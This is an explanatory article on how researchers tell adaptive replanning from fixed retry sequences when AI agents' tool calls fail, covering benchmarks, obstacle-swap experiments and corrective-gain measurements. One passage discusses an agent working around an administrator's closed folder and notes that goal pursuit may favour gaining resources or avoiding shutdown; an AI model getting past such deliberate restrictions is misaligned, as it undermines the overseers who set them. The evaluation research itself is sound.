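# Telling adaptive replanning from stereotyped retries when an AI agent's task is blocked

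## Blocked tasks and the rival explanations of a recovery

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a file editor or a booking service, and using the results to decide what to call next. Tools fail, and agents misuse them, so agents routinely have to recover from errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs of command-line tasks by seven models and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs.

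Such a recovery has two broad explanations. The agent may have replanned adaptively, meaning it worked out a new way to reach its goal that fits the particular obstacle. Or it may have tried the same moves it would try against any obstacle until one worked. The finished task can look the same either way, so researchers try to separate the two by changing the obstacle, the goal or the available tools and checking whether the agent's moves change to match. The larger question is how far a recovery counts as evidence that the agent pursues a goal at all.

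### The agent loop

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes what happens when a tool fails. The model writes a tool call, and the software around it runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole history back to the model. A failure triggers nothing else and reaches the model only as text in that history. The model can then repeat the call, change its arguments, call something else, or stop and answer in words.

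The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that any evaluation of an agent measures the harness and model together. Some harnesses retry failed calls on their own, so a recovery may come from the harness rather than the model. The guide also distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of calls, results and reasoning, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

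A block is a condition in the environment that makes the agent's current approach to its goal fail. Its cause is the fact that produces the failure, and its symptom is what the agent can observe. Several causes can produce the same symptom, and an agent that guesses the wrong cause can waste steps. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, after the run could no longer be recovered, the agent spent most of its remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem.

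In one of their transcripts, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a set location. It began its command with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights on Unix systems. The system replied that "sudo" could not be found, which meant the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its second command created the folder without "sudo" and then, only if that worked, used "sudo" to add a user group. The same message came back, which implied that the folder now existed. The agent nevertheless wrote that it could not create the folder there, tried a temporary directory, and finally built everything under the administrator's home directory, which was not the required location. It was trying to get around a restriction that did not exist, although its attempts at three locations look resourceful on a quick reading.

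### Kinds of failure

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, classify tool failures as explicit or implicit, and as transient or permanent. An explicit failure comes with an error, such as "Gateway Timeout". An implicit failure returns a normal-looking but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. A transient failure, such as "Resource Temporarily Locked", clears when the agent repeats the call, while a permanent one, such as "Access Forbidden", does not. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, injects each combination of these types at chosen points in 400 simulated tasks.

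The four combinations differ greatly in difficulty. When the prompt warned of possible tool failures, nine models recovered on average from 81% of explicit transient failures and 38% of explicit permanent ones. They recovered from about 28% of implicit transient failures and about 18% of implicit permanent ones. The 81% rate is the least informative about replanning, because an agent can recover from an explicit transient failure just by retrying.

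Implicit failures are hard partly because nothing prompts the agent to replan. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent's command to move into a code repository failed silently. The agent built an entire website in the wrong directory, and the first error message appeared 21 steps later.

After a permanent failure, a task is solvable only if another route to the goal exists. Some ToolMaze tasks are strict chains in which no tool has a substitute. When a tool in such a chain fails permanently, Zhu and colleagues count stopping and reporting the problem as the correct response and give no credit for persisting. Woo and colleagues add a category that is important for judging recoveries, ambiguous errors, such as a missing file or a bare failure code. The messages for these errors do not contain the facts needed to choose the right next action.

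### One error message, four policies

Suppose an agent has to save a report where a team can open it, and either of the team's two shared drives will do. The agent tries the first drive and receives only "write failed". The cause may be a full disk, a missing folder, or a lock that another program holds on an older file of the same name, so the failure is explicit but ambiguous. The full disk and the missing folder are permanent and the lock may clear with time, but the task is solvable in all three cases. The example assumes that the error message is true, but with real tools it may not be. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error, so that a blind retry duplicates them.

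The simplest policy is to repeat the same call, which works only if the lock clears. Some models tend to do this. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), the probability that a small model would issue a given failing call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Larger models repeat themselves less. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on office-software tasks and found same-call retries in 12.1% of the runs that contained any recovery move. For eight of the nine models, these retries were associated with lower scores.

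A fixed fallback sequence is a set of moves that an agent tries in the same order after any failure, whatever the cause. Suppose an agent that fails to save a report always repeats the call, then creates the folder and writes again, then writes under a new file name, then writes to the second drive, stopping as soon as one of these works. The second move succeeds if the folder is missing, the third if the file stays locked, and the fourth if the disk is full. The agent saves the report in all three cases, and the cause affects only where in the sequence it stops.

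A cue-triggered repertoire is a learned table that pairs each familiar symptom with a move. "Write failed" might be paired with checking the free space and listing the folder's contents. The results of those checks are new symptoms with their own entries. If there is no free space, the agent switches to the second drive. If the folder is missing, it creates one, and if the file is in use, it chooses a new file name. The agent can thus inspect the problem, make one suitable move and succeed without working out what the move will do. *PALADIN* (2025), a system for training agents to recover from tool failures, includes a repertoire by design. It stores over 55 examples of failures, matches each new failure to the closest example and applies the corresponding recovery action.

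In adaptive replanning, an agent chooses a new method because it predicts that the method will reach the goal given this obstacle. A replanning agent would probably run the same checks. It would then pick the second drive because the report will fit there and the team can open it. In the three cases above, its actions may exactly match those the repertoire would produce.

| Policy | Full disk | Missing folder | Locked file |
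|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same call | Never succeeds | Never succeeds | Succeeds only if the lock clears |
| Fixed fallback sequence | Succeeds on the fourth move | Succeeds on the second move | Succeeds on the third move, or sooner if the lock clears |
| Cue-triggered repertoire | Checks, then uses the second drive | Checks, then creates the folder | Checks, then uses a new name |
| Adaptive replanning | Checks, then uses the second drive | Checks, then creates the folder | Checks, then uses a new name |

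Three of the four policies save the report in every case, so a success rate cannot distinguish them. Yet many benchmarks report success rates. Terminal-Bench, the source of the tasks that Zhao and colleagues studied, passes a run if the final state of the environment satisfies its tests, regardless of the steps in between.

Pysklo and colleagues found that agents looked up a correct value in 79.8% of the runs with any recovery move, and that this was associated with higher scores for eight of the nine models. Fallbacks were rare, at 7.4%, and were associated with lower scores for seven. The researchers conclude that stronger models favor adaptive recovery over repetition. The counts are evidence against blind retrying as the usual policy, but they can't distinguish between the last two rows of the table, because an agent working through any good repertoire of moves would also look things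 up first. Another language model labeled the moves from transcripts, which show what the agent did but not why. A statistical comparison can measure how well each policy predicts a set of runs, but it needs runs in which the predictions differ.

Suppose the first disk is full, and the agent learned earlier in the task that the team has lost access to the second drive. An agent that relies on a repertoire of stock responses would still save the report to the second drive, where nobody can read it. An agent that replans would look for another solution, such as compressing the report or deleting its own temporary files.

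### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition excludes systems that produce a good result by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The definition is also stricter than the usage that counts a language model in a loop as an agent, and whether a given language model meets it is an open question.

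Their main example is a mouse that stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now compare a mouse that chooses by consequences with one that always goes right. Both find the cheese 70% of the time, and no amount of watching them on this floor will separate them. Change the ice so that *p* = 0.25, and the better choice becomes left, because the mouse will probably slip to the right. A mouse that chooses by consequences switches and keeps its 70%. The other drops to 30%.

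In every behavioral test for adaptive replanning, the tester changes what the agent's actions will achieve, holds as much else fixed as possible, and checks whether the agent's choice of route changes in the direction the goal requires. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of adaptation as a test for whether a system's influence on a variable is goal-directed.

Two conditions in their account also apply to language models. The first is awareness. The mouse can adapt only if it finds out about the change, for instance through repeated trials. Similarly, an agent that sees "write failed" and cannot inspect the disk cannot fit its response to the cause, however capable it is, so a fair test must give the agent a way to find the cause.

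The other condition concerns where the adaptation takes place. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent on this definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in the same way, because the policy is frozen once training ends. A cue-triggered repertoire is like the thermostat. Training selected its moves because they worked, and they keep working only while the obstacles resemble those in training. A language model's weights are usually frozen during a task too, but the model reads the results of its actions, so its choices can still change within a run. Experiments can test whether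 they change in the right way.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the model GPT-OSS-20B navigated grid mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key in all 100 runs, which looks like pursuit of a means to an end. When the researchers removed the door, so that the key had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Most of the key-collecting therefore depended on the key being useful, but some did not, and the mazes with doors could not have revealed this on their own.

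The explanation of a recovery matters most when the obstacle is deliberate. Suppose an administrator has closed a folder and an agent finds another way to write to it. If the agent got through by adaptive replanning, the workaround is evidence that it selects actions for their outcomes, and there is reason to expect new workarounds against new restrictions. Kenton and colleagues note that competent pursuit of goals can be dangerous, because it may go wrong in conditions that designers did not anticipate and because acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals. If the agent got through on the third item of a fixed sequence, the breach is just as real, but it is weak evidence of what the agent would do once that item stopped working, and blocking the item may be enough. Giving up can also be misread. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent may fail because it lacks the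 ability to reach a goal rather than because it has none, so giving up at a closed folder does not show that the agent would respect the restriction if it knew how to get around it.

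## Changing the cause of a block while its symptom stays the same

An obstacle swap applies the test of the mouse on the ice to a blocked task. The tester prepares two versions of the task that have different causes for the block but give the agent the same first symptom. An agent that fits its moves to the obstacle should behave differently in the two versions once it has had a chance to find out which obstacle it faces. An agent with a fixed fallback sequence should try the same moves in the same order in both. (Varying the message while the cause stays the same is a separate test.)

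### Running the swap

For the report-saving task, the tester could use the two permanent causes, the full disk and the missing folder, and proceed as follows:

1. Build two copies of the environment that differ only in the cause. In one copy the first drive is full, and in the other the target folder does not exist.
2. Make the first write return "write failed" in both copies, with the same error code and the same delay. Remove earlier clues, such as a directory listing in which the folder is already absent.
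3. Leave the agent a way to find the cause, such as one command that reports free space and another that lists folders.
4. Run the agent many times in each copy and record, in order, every check it makes and every repair it attempts.

When the first write fails, the agent has received the same text in both copies. A language model's next action depends only on that text and on random sampling, so no policy can respond differently to the two causes at this step. The tester checks whether the agent goes on to probe, meaning that it takes an action whose result differs between the two causes, and whether its later moves depend on that result.

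Probing is weak evidence by itself, because an agent may list the folder after every failure out of habit and then ignore the listing. Failure to probe is more informative, because an agent that never looks can match its repair to the cause only by luck. Animal researchers have scored probes similarly. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees that had learned to stand blocks upright for food were sometimes given a sham block that could not stand. When the sham looked the same as a working block, the chimpanzees did not inspect it, but human children in a similar task did.

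A failed repair can also help the agent diagnose the block. If the agent tries to create the folder and learns that it already exists, it has ruled out a missing folder as the cause, even though it wasn't trying to investigate. The tester therefore has to record the replies to failed repairs as well as the results of deliberate checks.

Changing the cause of a block while keeping its symptom the same can expose an agent that follows a fixed sequence of retries. But an agent that has learned a set response to each familiar cue, such as signs of a full disk or a missing folder, would also pass this test. Only causes that training is unlikely to have covered could distinguish these learned responses from replanning.

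### Measuring how far the moves differ

The tester can tally the first repair that the agent attempts in each run and compare the two sets of proportions. If *P*(*x*) is the proportion of full-disk runs in which the first repair is *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the same proportion for the missing folder, the total variation distance between them is

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over all the repairs. The distance is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the agent never makes the same repair under both causes. Here is an invented example with 100 runs per cause:

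| First repair attempted | Full disk | Missing folder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same call | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Create the folder | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Use a new file name | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Use the second drive | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The differences add up to 1.20, so the distance is 0.60. Someone who saw only the first repair and had to guess which of two equally likely causes led to it could therefore be right (1 + 0.60)/2 = 80% of the time.

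Small samples inflate the measured distance. If an agent ignores the cause and picks uniformly at random among four repairs, the true distance is zero, but the measured distance will average about 0.2 with 20 runs per cause and about 0.1 with 100. The tester can estimate this noise by repeatedly shuffling the cause labels among the runs and recomputing the distance.

The distance also doesn't measure whether the agent chose well. An agent that tended to create folders when the disk was full, and to free up space when the folder was missing, could score as high as a sensible one. The tester has to check that the repairs an agent uses more often under a given cause can fix that cause. With more than two causes, the tester can use the mutual information between cause and route instead of the distance.

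### How success cuts a sequence short

The main mistake in an obstacle swap is to compare the runs' final moves. In the report-saving example, the fixed sequence ends with creating the folder if the folder is missing and with saving to the second drive if the disk is full. The total variation distance between the final moves is therefore 1, the highest possible value, even though the agent paid no attention to the cause. The number of attempts and the set of moves used also differ. All of these differences arise because success stopped the sequence at different points.

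The remedy is to compare the order of attempts before success. The fixed sequence produces "repeat, create folder" under one cause and "repeat, create folder, new name, second drive" under the other, so the shorter list is the beginning of the longer one. An agent that checks first and acts on the result would create the folder in one case and go to the second drive in the other, so its lists would differ from the first repair onward.

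Even when attempts are compared in order, an agent can seem to respond to the cause when it doesn't. An agent that tries the four moves in random order, whatever the cause, has the same distribution of first attempts in both copies. By the second attempt, the runs that started with a working move have ended, and the working moves differ between the copies. The remaining runs therefore differ too, and the distance at the second attempt is about 0.11. The first attempt doesn't have this problem because no run has ended yet. For later attempts, the tester can avoid it by comparing only runs in which the same attempts have failed so far.

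### The inverted trap tube

The design goes back to experiments on tool use in monkeys. *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) reports tests of four capuchins that could already push food out of a tube with a stick. The new tube had a hole with a small trap beneath it, so the food came out or fell into the trap depending on where the monkey inserted the stick. Across 140 trials, three monkeys did no better than chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of the last 60 trials.

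Visalberghi and Limongelli then turned the tube over, so that the trap sat above the food and could not catch it. Rb still avoided the trap, as Martin-Ordas and Call (2009) recount in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*. Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that Rb had been following a learned rule based on distance, although its success rate alone would suggest that it understood the trap. But when Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, gave chimpanzees the trap tube, two succeeded, and a second experiment ruled out a distance rule as the explanation.

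One criticism of the inverted tube is that turning it over changes its appearance as well as its function, so an animal that stops avoiding the trap may just be treating the tube as a new problem. An obstacle swap avoids this problem in tests of AI agents by keeping the first symptom exactly the same.

The other fault is that an animal can keep avoiding a harmless trap out of habit without making a mistake, because the food comes out at either end. *Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees’ folk physics* (Silva, Page and Silva, 2005) found that adult humans also showed an unnecessary bias toward one end of the tube in such problems. The report-saving task has the same weakness. The second drive works whether the first disk is full or the folder is missing, so an agent that goes straight to that drive in both cases is behaving sensibly, even though its total variation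 distance is zero.

Seed and colleagues, whose work Martin-Ordas and Call also describe, addressed the problem with a tube that had one working trap and one harmless one, so that the wrong choice lost the food. Seven rooks solved two versions of this task, but only one rook did well when the researchers changed how the apparatus looked and kept the causal relations the same. In the report-saving task, the tester could close the second drive. The agent would then have to free up space in one copy and create a folder in the other, and neither repair would work in both.

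Martin-Ordas and Call tested eight apes that had already mastered the trap tube, using a real trap and a fake one that looked the same except that no hole connected it to the tube. Before the fake-trap trials, the apes could drag food through the tube with their fingers, which gave them a chance to discover that nothing fell. On average, the apes avoided the real trap in 87% of trials and the fake one in 72%. For a choice between two sides, this difference is a total variation distance of 0.15.

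Martin-Ordas and Call count four of the eight animals as no longer avoiding the fake trap. Two of those four still avoided it in two-thirds of their 36 trials, a rate just short of statistical significance. A graded measure describes such animals better than a pass or fail, and the same is likely true of agents that adapt in only some runs.

### Failures that clear and failures that last

Benchmarks for AI agents have mostly varied whether a block clears when the agent repeats the call, rather than what caused the block. ToolMaze, from Zhu and colleagues, does this with unusually tight control over which routes to the goal exist.

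Each ToolMaze task starts as a graph. The nodes are calls to simulated tools, from a set of 270, and the arrows between them show which call needs the output of which other call. There are 100 tasks at each of four levels:

- The first level has a single chain of calls with no alternatives.
- At the second level, one step has a substitute, which may be another tool or a short series of tools.
- The third level offers two separate multi-tool paths for part of the task.
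- The fourth combines several such choices, with six valid paths per task on average.

The researchers list every valid path before a language model writes the user's request, so they know in advance whether another route exists and how long the shortest one is.

The software injects the failure when the agent calls a chosen tool. If the task offers alternative tools, the first one the agent calls fails and the others keep working, so the agent cannot avoid the block through a lucky first choice. Transient failures last exactly one call. Each of the 400 tasks runs once without a failure and once with each of the four failure types, for a total of 2,000 test cases. Every model receives the same injected replies.

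Two measures go beyond task success. The recovery rate is

(runs in which the agent met the failure and recovered) / (runs in which the agent met the failure).

Retrying counts as recovery from a transient failure, as does taking an alternative path or stopping when the task has become unsolvable. The recovery cost measures wasted calls. For a run that met the failure, it is

*C* = 1 − *s* · *c*\* / max(*c*, *c*\*),

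where *c* is the number of tool calls from the failure to the end of the run, *c*\* is the smallest number that would have sufficed, and *s* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it did not. An agent that needs five calls where four would do has a cost of 0.2, and an agent that fails the task has a cost of 1. The published figure averages *C* over all runs, with a zero for runs that never met the failure. This makes costs hard to compare between models, because an agent that breaks down before reaching the faulty tool lowers its average.

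Zhu and colleagues ran nine models with two prompts. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task and to take every fact from a tool. The failure-aware prompt adds that tools may fail or return unexpected data, that other combinations of tools may do the same job, and that the agent should check results for coherence and stop if no approach can work. The failure-aware prompt raised every model's overall score by 1.5 to 20.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recovered from 8% of implicit transient failures with the standard prompt and 55% with the failure-aware one. A retry is enough to clear these failures, so with the standard prompt the model had largely failed to detect that the data were wrong.

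With the failure-aware prompt, agents recovered on average from 81% of explicit transient failures and 38% of explicit permanent ones. In the same runs, average recovery was 37.15 percentage points lower for implicit failures than for explicit ones. The gap was smaller for permanent failures, where recovery was already low and had less room to fall.

Recovery also depended on the type of alternative available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 61% of explicit permanent failures when it only had to replace one step, and from 35% when it had to find a separate multi-tool path. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 73% and 41%. An agent's repertoire of learned responses could easily include swapping in an equivalent tool, so the drop on longer detours is a reason not to read the higher figures as evidence of general replanning.

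Recovery also improved more slowly with model size than ordinary success did. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in success on tasks without failures, but 4.88 points in the recovery rate. Differences in training may explain part of this 3.66-fold gap, because the six models came from four developers.

The explicit transient and permanent failures differ in their symptoms as well as their causes, so they do not form a true obstacle swap. The main text of the paper gives a 404 error as an example of both, but the appendix lists nine messages for transient failures and twelve for permanent ones. The two lists have no messages or status codes in common. For example, "Service Temporarily Unavailable" appears only on the transient list, and "Tool Permanently Removed" only on the permanent one. The first error message therefore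 shows which kind of failure occurred, and a short table of messages would be enough to choose between retrying and switching. The difference between 81% and 38% could reflect the different messages, the greater difficulty of rerouting, or both.

The implicit failures come closer to changing the cause while keeping the symptom. Transient and permanent ones use the same nine kinds of corruption, such as a negative price or a count of ten items beside an empty list. An agent that notices an error cannot tell from the kind of corruption whether the error will last, so it has to repeat the call to find out.

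Even with perfectly matched symptoms, this comparison would run into the truncation trap, because repeating the call is both the natural way to probe the cause and the first step of a typical fixed sequence. An agent might always retry once, then try a substitute, then stop. It would end on the retry after a transient failure and on the substitute after a permanent one, without diagnosing either. The failure-aware prompt nearly supplies this sequence, since its sample report of an aborted task mentions both a retry and the lack of alternatives. High recovery rates in ToolMaze would therefore be weak evidence of replanning. The low rates are more informative, because they imply that many models do not reliably carry out even this simple sequence.

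### Fixing in advance what can work

Random failures make recovery harder to judge because a blind retry may happen to work and a reasonable one may not. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, address this by deciding at the start of each run what can still succeed. In one scenario, the original path remains viable, so the agent can retry. In another, one tool stays blocked for the whole run, and the agent must switch to an equivalent. In the impossible scenario, every path is blocked, and the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person.

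Temporary failures can also occur in these scenarios. Each call to an unblocked tool has a 40% chance of triggering one of nine failures, with at most five per run and two in a row on the same tool. The researchers added this system to existing benchmarks for customer service and function calling, and tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 points. The one exception was on a set of only 50 tasks, where the difference was within the noise.

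The comparison between retrying and switching resembles an obstacle swap, but the results do not show whether agents told the two situations apart. Chen and colleagues report success for the scenarios combined, and they use the impossible scenario only in training because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. Temporary failures never occur more than twice in a row on one tool, so an agent that always retries twice and then switches would respond correctly to both solvable scenarios, even if every error message were the same.

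In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added a table to the agent's prompt that listed, for each tool and type of error, how often earlier runs had recovered and which tool could serve as a substitute. The prompt also included rules, such as retrying at least once before doing anything else. On 402 retail tasks with injected failures, these additions raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining. The substitutes and rules contributed much more than the statistics. An agent can therefore get much better at recovering by looking up each symptom in a repertoire of responses.

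### A request that was never sent and a reply that was lost

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) includes a pair of failures that differ in what actually happened to the environment. The agents work in an isolated installation of GitLab, a web application for managing code and tracking issues. They must read some files, look at the existing issues, create exactly one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplies the text of the issue and the report, so the tasks test execution and recovery rather than writing. Gupta scores the final state of the application separately from full success, which also requires the specified reads, the verification and a correctly formatted answer.

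In one condition, the agent's request to create a GitLab issue never leaves its software. In another, GitLab creates the issue but the agent never receives the reply. The agent should resend the request in the first case, but doing so in the second could create a duplicate. These two conditions suit an obstacle swap, provided that the agent sees the same message in both and can check the list of issues.

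When a request had not been sent, GPT-4o mini completed 5 of 12 runs with only a neutral reminder, and 10 of 12 when told what had been executed and advised on the next step. Two much newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, completed every recoverable case that Gupta observed, with or without the advice. They may well have checked what had happened and acted on it. However, an automatic recovery policy was active in every condition, so the success can't be attributed to the models alone. The benchmark's software also guards against duplicate writes, so blind resending may be as harmless as avoiding an inverted trap.

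Gupta's main comparison tested different advice, not different causes. It covered 1,944 planned runs with three older models, in conditions that included short rate limits (temporary refusals after too many requests), bursts of server errors, forged verification results and revoked permissions. Advice that listed the unfinished steps lowered GPT-4o mini's full success rate by 8.33 points compared with a neutral reminder to take another turn, but made no clear difference for GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1.

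In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini failed with the advice and succeeded with the neutral reminder, the block was a rate limit lasting one or five seconds. The agent treated this temporary block as final. It called none of the six tools still available and reported that the task was incomplete. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." That instruction may have caused the failures, but Gupta cautions that another part of the advice may have been responsible. In a separate study with GPT-6.1 Sol, only the neutral reminder led to success in 17 cases, all during bursts of server errors. There were no cases in which only the advice led to success.

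These conditions vary more than the cause of a block. The one-second and five-second rate limits affect different operations, and an experiment on waiting times also changed the error text, so Gupta draws no conclusion about timing alone from either comparison. The unsent request and the lost reply would make a cleaner test if both returned the same timeout and nothing prevented duplicates. An agent that always resent the request would then create a duplicate issue when only the reply was lost, while an agent that never resent it would leave the issue missing when the request was never sent. Checking the issue list before resending would prevent both errors, though an agent could have learned to do this as a single rule for timeouts.

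## Changing what the error message says

In the converse of the obstacle swap, the tester edits only the error message and leaves the failed call and the environment unchanged. An agent that uses feedback should change its next action when the new message gives it reason to expect a different action to work, and it should ignore rewording that keeps the same meaning. For example, changing "disk full" to "folder not found" should lead the agent to try a different repair, but changing it to "no space left on device" should not.

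In the report-saving task, suppose the first drive really is full. After the same failed write, the tester could return any of these messages:

| Type of feedback | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Bare failure | "Write failed" | Check the disk and the folder |
| Error category | "Storage error" | Check the disk first |
| Full diagnosis | "Disk full, 0 bytes free" | Free some space or use the second drive |
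| Misleading diagnosis | "Folder not found" | Look for the folder, then drop the diagnosis |
| False success | "Report saved" | Move on, or verify if the report matters |

An agent with a fixed fallback sequence would start with the same move after all four failure messages and would stop after the false success message. Because some of the messages are false, an agent can respond sensibly and still fail, so the tester should score the next action rather than the outcome. The tester can also use total variation distance here, which should be large between messages that call for different repairs and no larger than sampling noise between two wordings of the same message.

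An agent with a cue-triggered repertoire would pass most of this test, since its responses are tied to symptoms. It is more likely to fail when the error message gives a misleading diagnosis that conflicts with something the agent has already seen. If the message says the folder is missing but the agent listed the folder's contents just before the write, an agent that responds only to the latest message would still create the folder. An agent that was working out how to save the report should notice the conflict and check the disk.

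### Corrective gain

Unless a failure is transient, the error message should at least make the agent less likely to repeat the call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan tested this on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. All six worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and calendars. Three also repaired short Python programs, with the interpreter's own output as feedback. Gumaan made each failing call by breaking a correct one in a set way, such as writing a date as "September 19, 2026" where the tool needed "2026-09-19", so every model faced the same kinds of mistake.

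The study's main measure is the corrective gain. Let *p*(before) be the probability that a model writes a particular call that will fail. Now add that call and its error message to the conversation, and let *p*(failed) be the probability that the model writes the same call again. The corrective gain is

*G* = ln *p*(before) − ln *p*(failed).

A positive gain means the record of the failure made repetition less likely, as the designers of agent software intend, and a negative gain means it made repetition more likely. Gain is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of *e*, about 2.7.

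Recording a failure does two things at once. It puts the text of the call into the conversation, where the model can copy it, and it informs the model that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan also recorded the same call with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." If *p*(neutral) is the probability of a repeat after that reply, then

copying = ln *p*(neutral) − ln *p*(before),

meaning = ln *p*(failed) − ln *p*(neutral),

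and the two terms add up to −*G*.

For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the copying term averaged 11.67 nats on the office tasks and the meaning term averaged 2.24, so

−*G* = 11.67 + 2.24 = 13.91.

The gain was therefore −13.91 nats, and copying accounted for 84% of the change. The probability of writing the whole call rose 1.1-million-fold, which is possible only because any exact string starts out very improbable. The change per token (a word or piece of a word) was 0.71 nats, or roughly a doubling of probability. The meaning term was positive, so the error message made repetition slightly more likely than the neutral reply did. The gain would have been positive only if the meaning term had been below −11.67.

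All six models had negative gains on the office tasks. The average was −17.38 nats, and copying accounted for 83% of it. Gumaan also compared the probabilities of the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of their total rose from 0.06 to 0.54, as mentioned earlier. If the models had always chosen the most likely next token, they would have repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the attempt. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but only by 4.30 nats.

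In program repair, the meaning term was slightly negative, so the interpreter's error messages pushed the models away from the faulty program. But copying outweighed this effect by a median ratio of about 61 to 1.

Gumaan also tried replies that falsely reported that the failing call had worked. Only the smallest model was clearly less likely to repeat the call after a failure message than after a false success message. Three models were more likely to repeat it after the failure message, and two showed no clear difference. This comparison is a weak test of whether a model reads the message, because an agent that believed either reply would have little reason to repeat the call. A better test would check whether the agent moves on after a reported success and tries to fix the problem after a reported failure.

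### Rewording the message or removing the call

Gumaan varied how the conversation recorded the failure for two of the models. Cutting the error message to a bare category changed the log-probability of a repeat by −0.28 nats, and adding a description of the tool and a hint about the right argument changed it by −0.20. Both changes are within the noise. Quoting the failed call in the message, as Python's error reports often do, raised the log-probability by 0.71 nats, and a second failure of the same call added 3.33. These results fit the copying explanation, since extra copies of the call had a clear effect while extra information had little. They cover only whether the model repeats the failed call, so a fuller message might still help it choose a better call when it tries something else.

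Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks for up to six steps each, and compared the standard record with four remedies: telling the model not to repeat failed calls, deleting the failed attempt, replacing the call with a short description of the error, and blocking the model from writing the exact text of a failed call again.

| Remedy | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
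|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard record) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deleting the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Describing the error without the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Blocking the exact text | 42% | 8% | 12% |

Deleting the attempt caused the most repetition because the model always chose its most likely next token, so restoring the earlier conversation produced the same call. Random sampling would weaken this effect. The instruction raised the success rate, but its effect on exact repeats was within the noise. The block clearly reduced exact repeats and the description probably did, but neither increased the number of tasks solved. In the probability measurements on all six models, the description removed 76% of the rise in repetition. With two of the models, a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well as the description,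 so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from the diagnosis.

The model sometimes repeated itself less without changing its plan. On one task with the standard record, it wrote the same faulty file-writing call five times. With the block in place, it kept the call and added fragments of the error message as an extra argument. A text comparison would count these calls as new actions, although they all try the same route to the goal.

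A small model may therefore make stereotyped retries because the failed call is in the conversation, rather than because it has learned to retry. A tester can check this by replacing the call with a description of it and running the task again.

### Do larger models respond differently?

Within each model family, the gains for Gumaan's larger models were less negative. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rejects the line as a prediction for large models.

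Woo and colleagues later measured corrective gain in an exploratory analysis of open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It averaged +0.45 nats per token for the smaller group of models and +0.52 for the larger group, but in about 12% of items the record of the failure still made repetition more likely. The effect Gumaan found is therefore not typical of these larger models. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they cannot show at what size the sign changes.

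A positive gain does not prove that a model uses the message. A model that never repeated a failed call would have a positive gain, even though repeating is the right response to some transient errors. The main experiment by Woo and colleagues is more informative. They gave the models the same tasks with three kinds of error: a transient one, where the correct response was to repeat the call; a fixable one that named the value to change, where it was to correct the call; and an unrecoverable one, such as a permission denial, where it was to stop. They also tested each error with one added sentence of advice.

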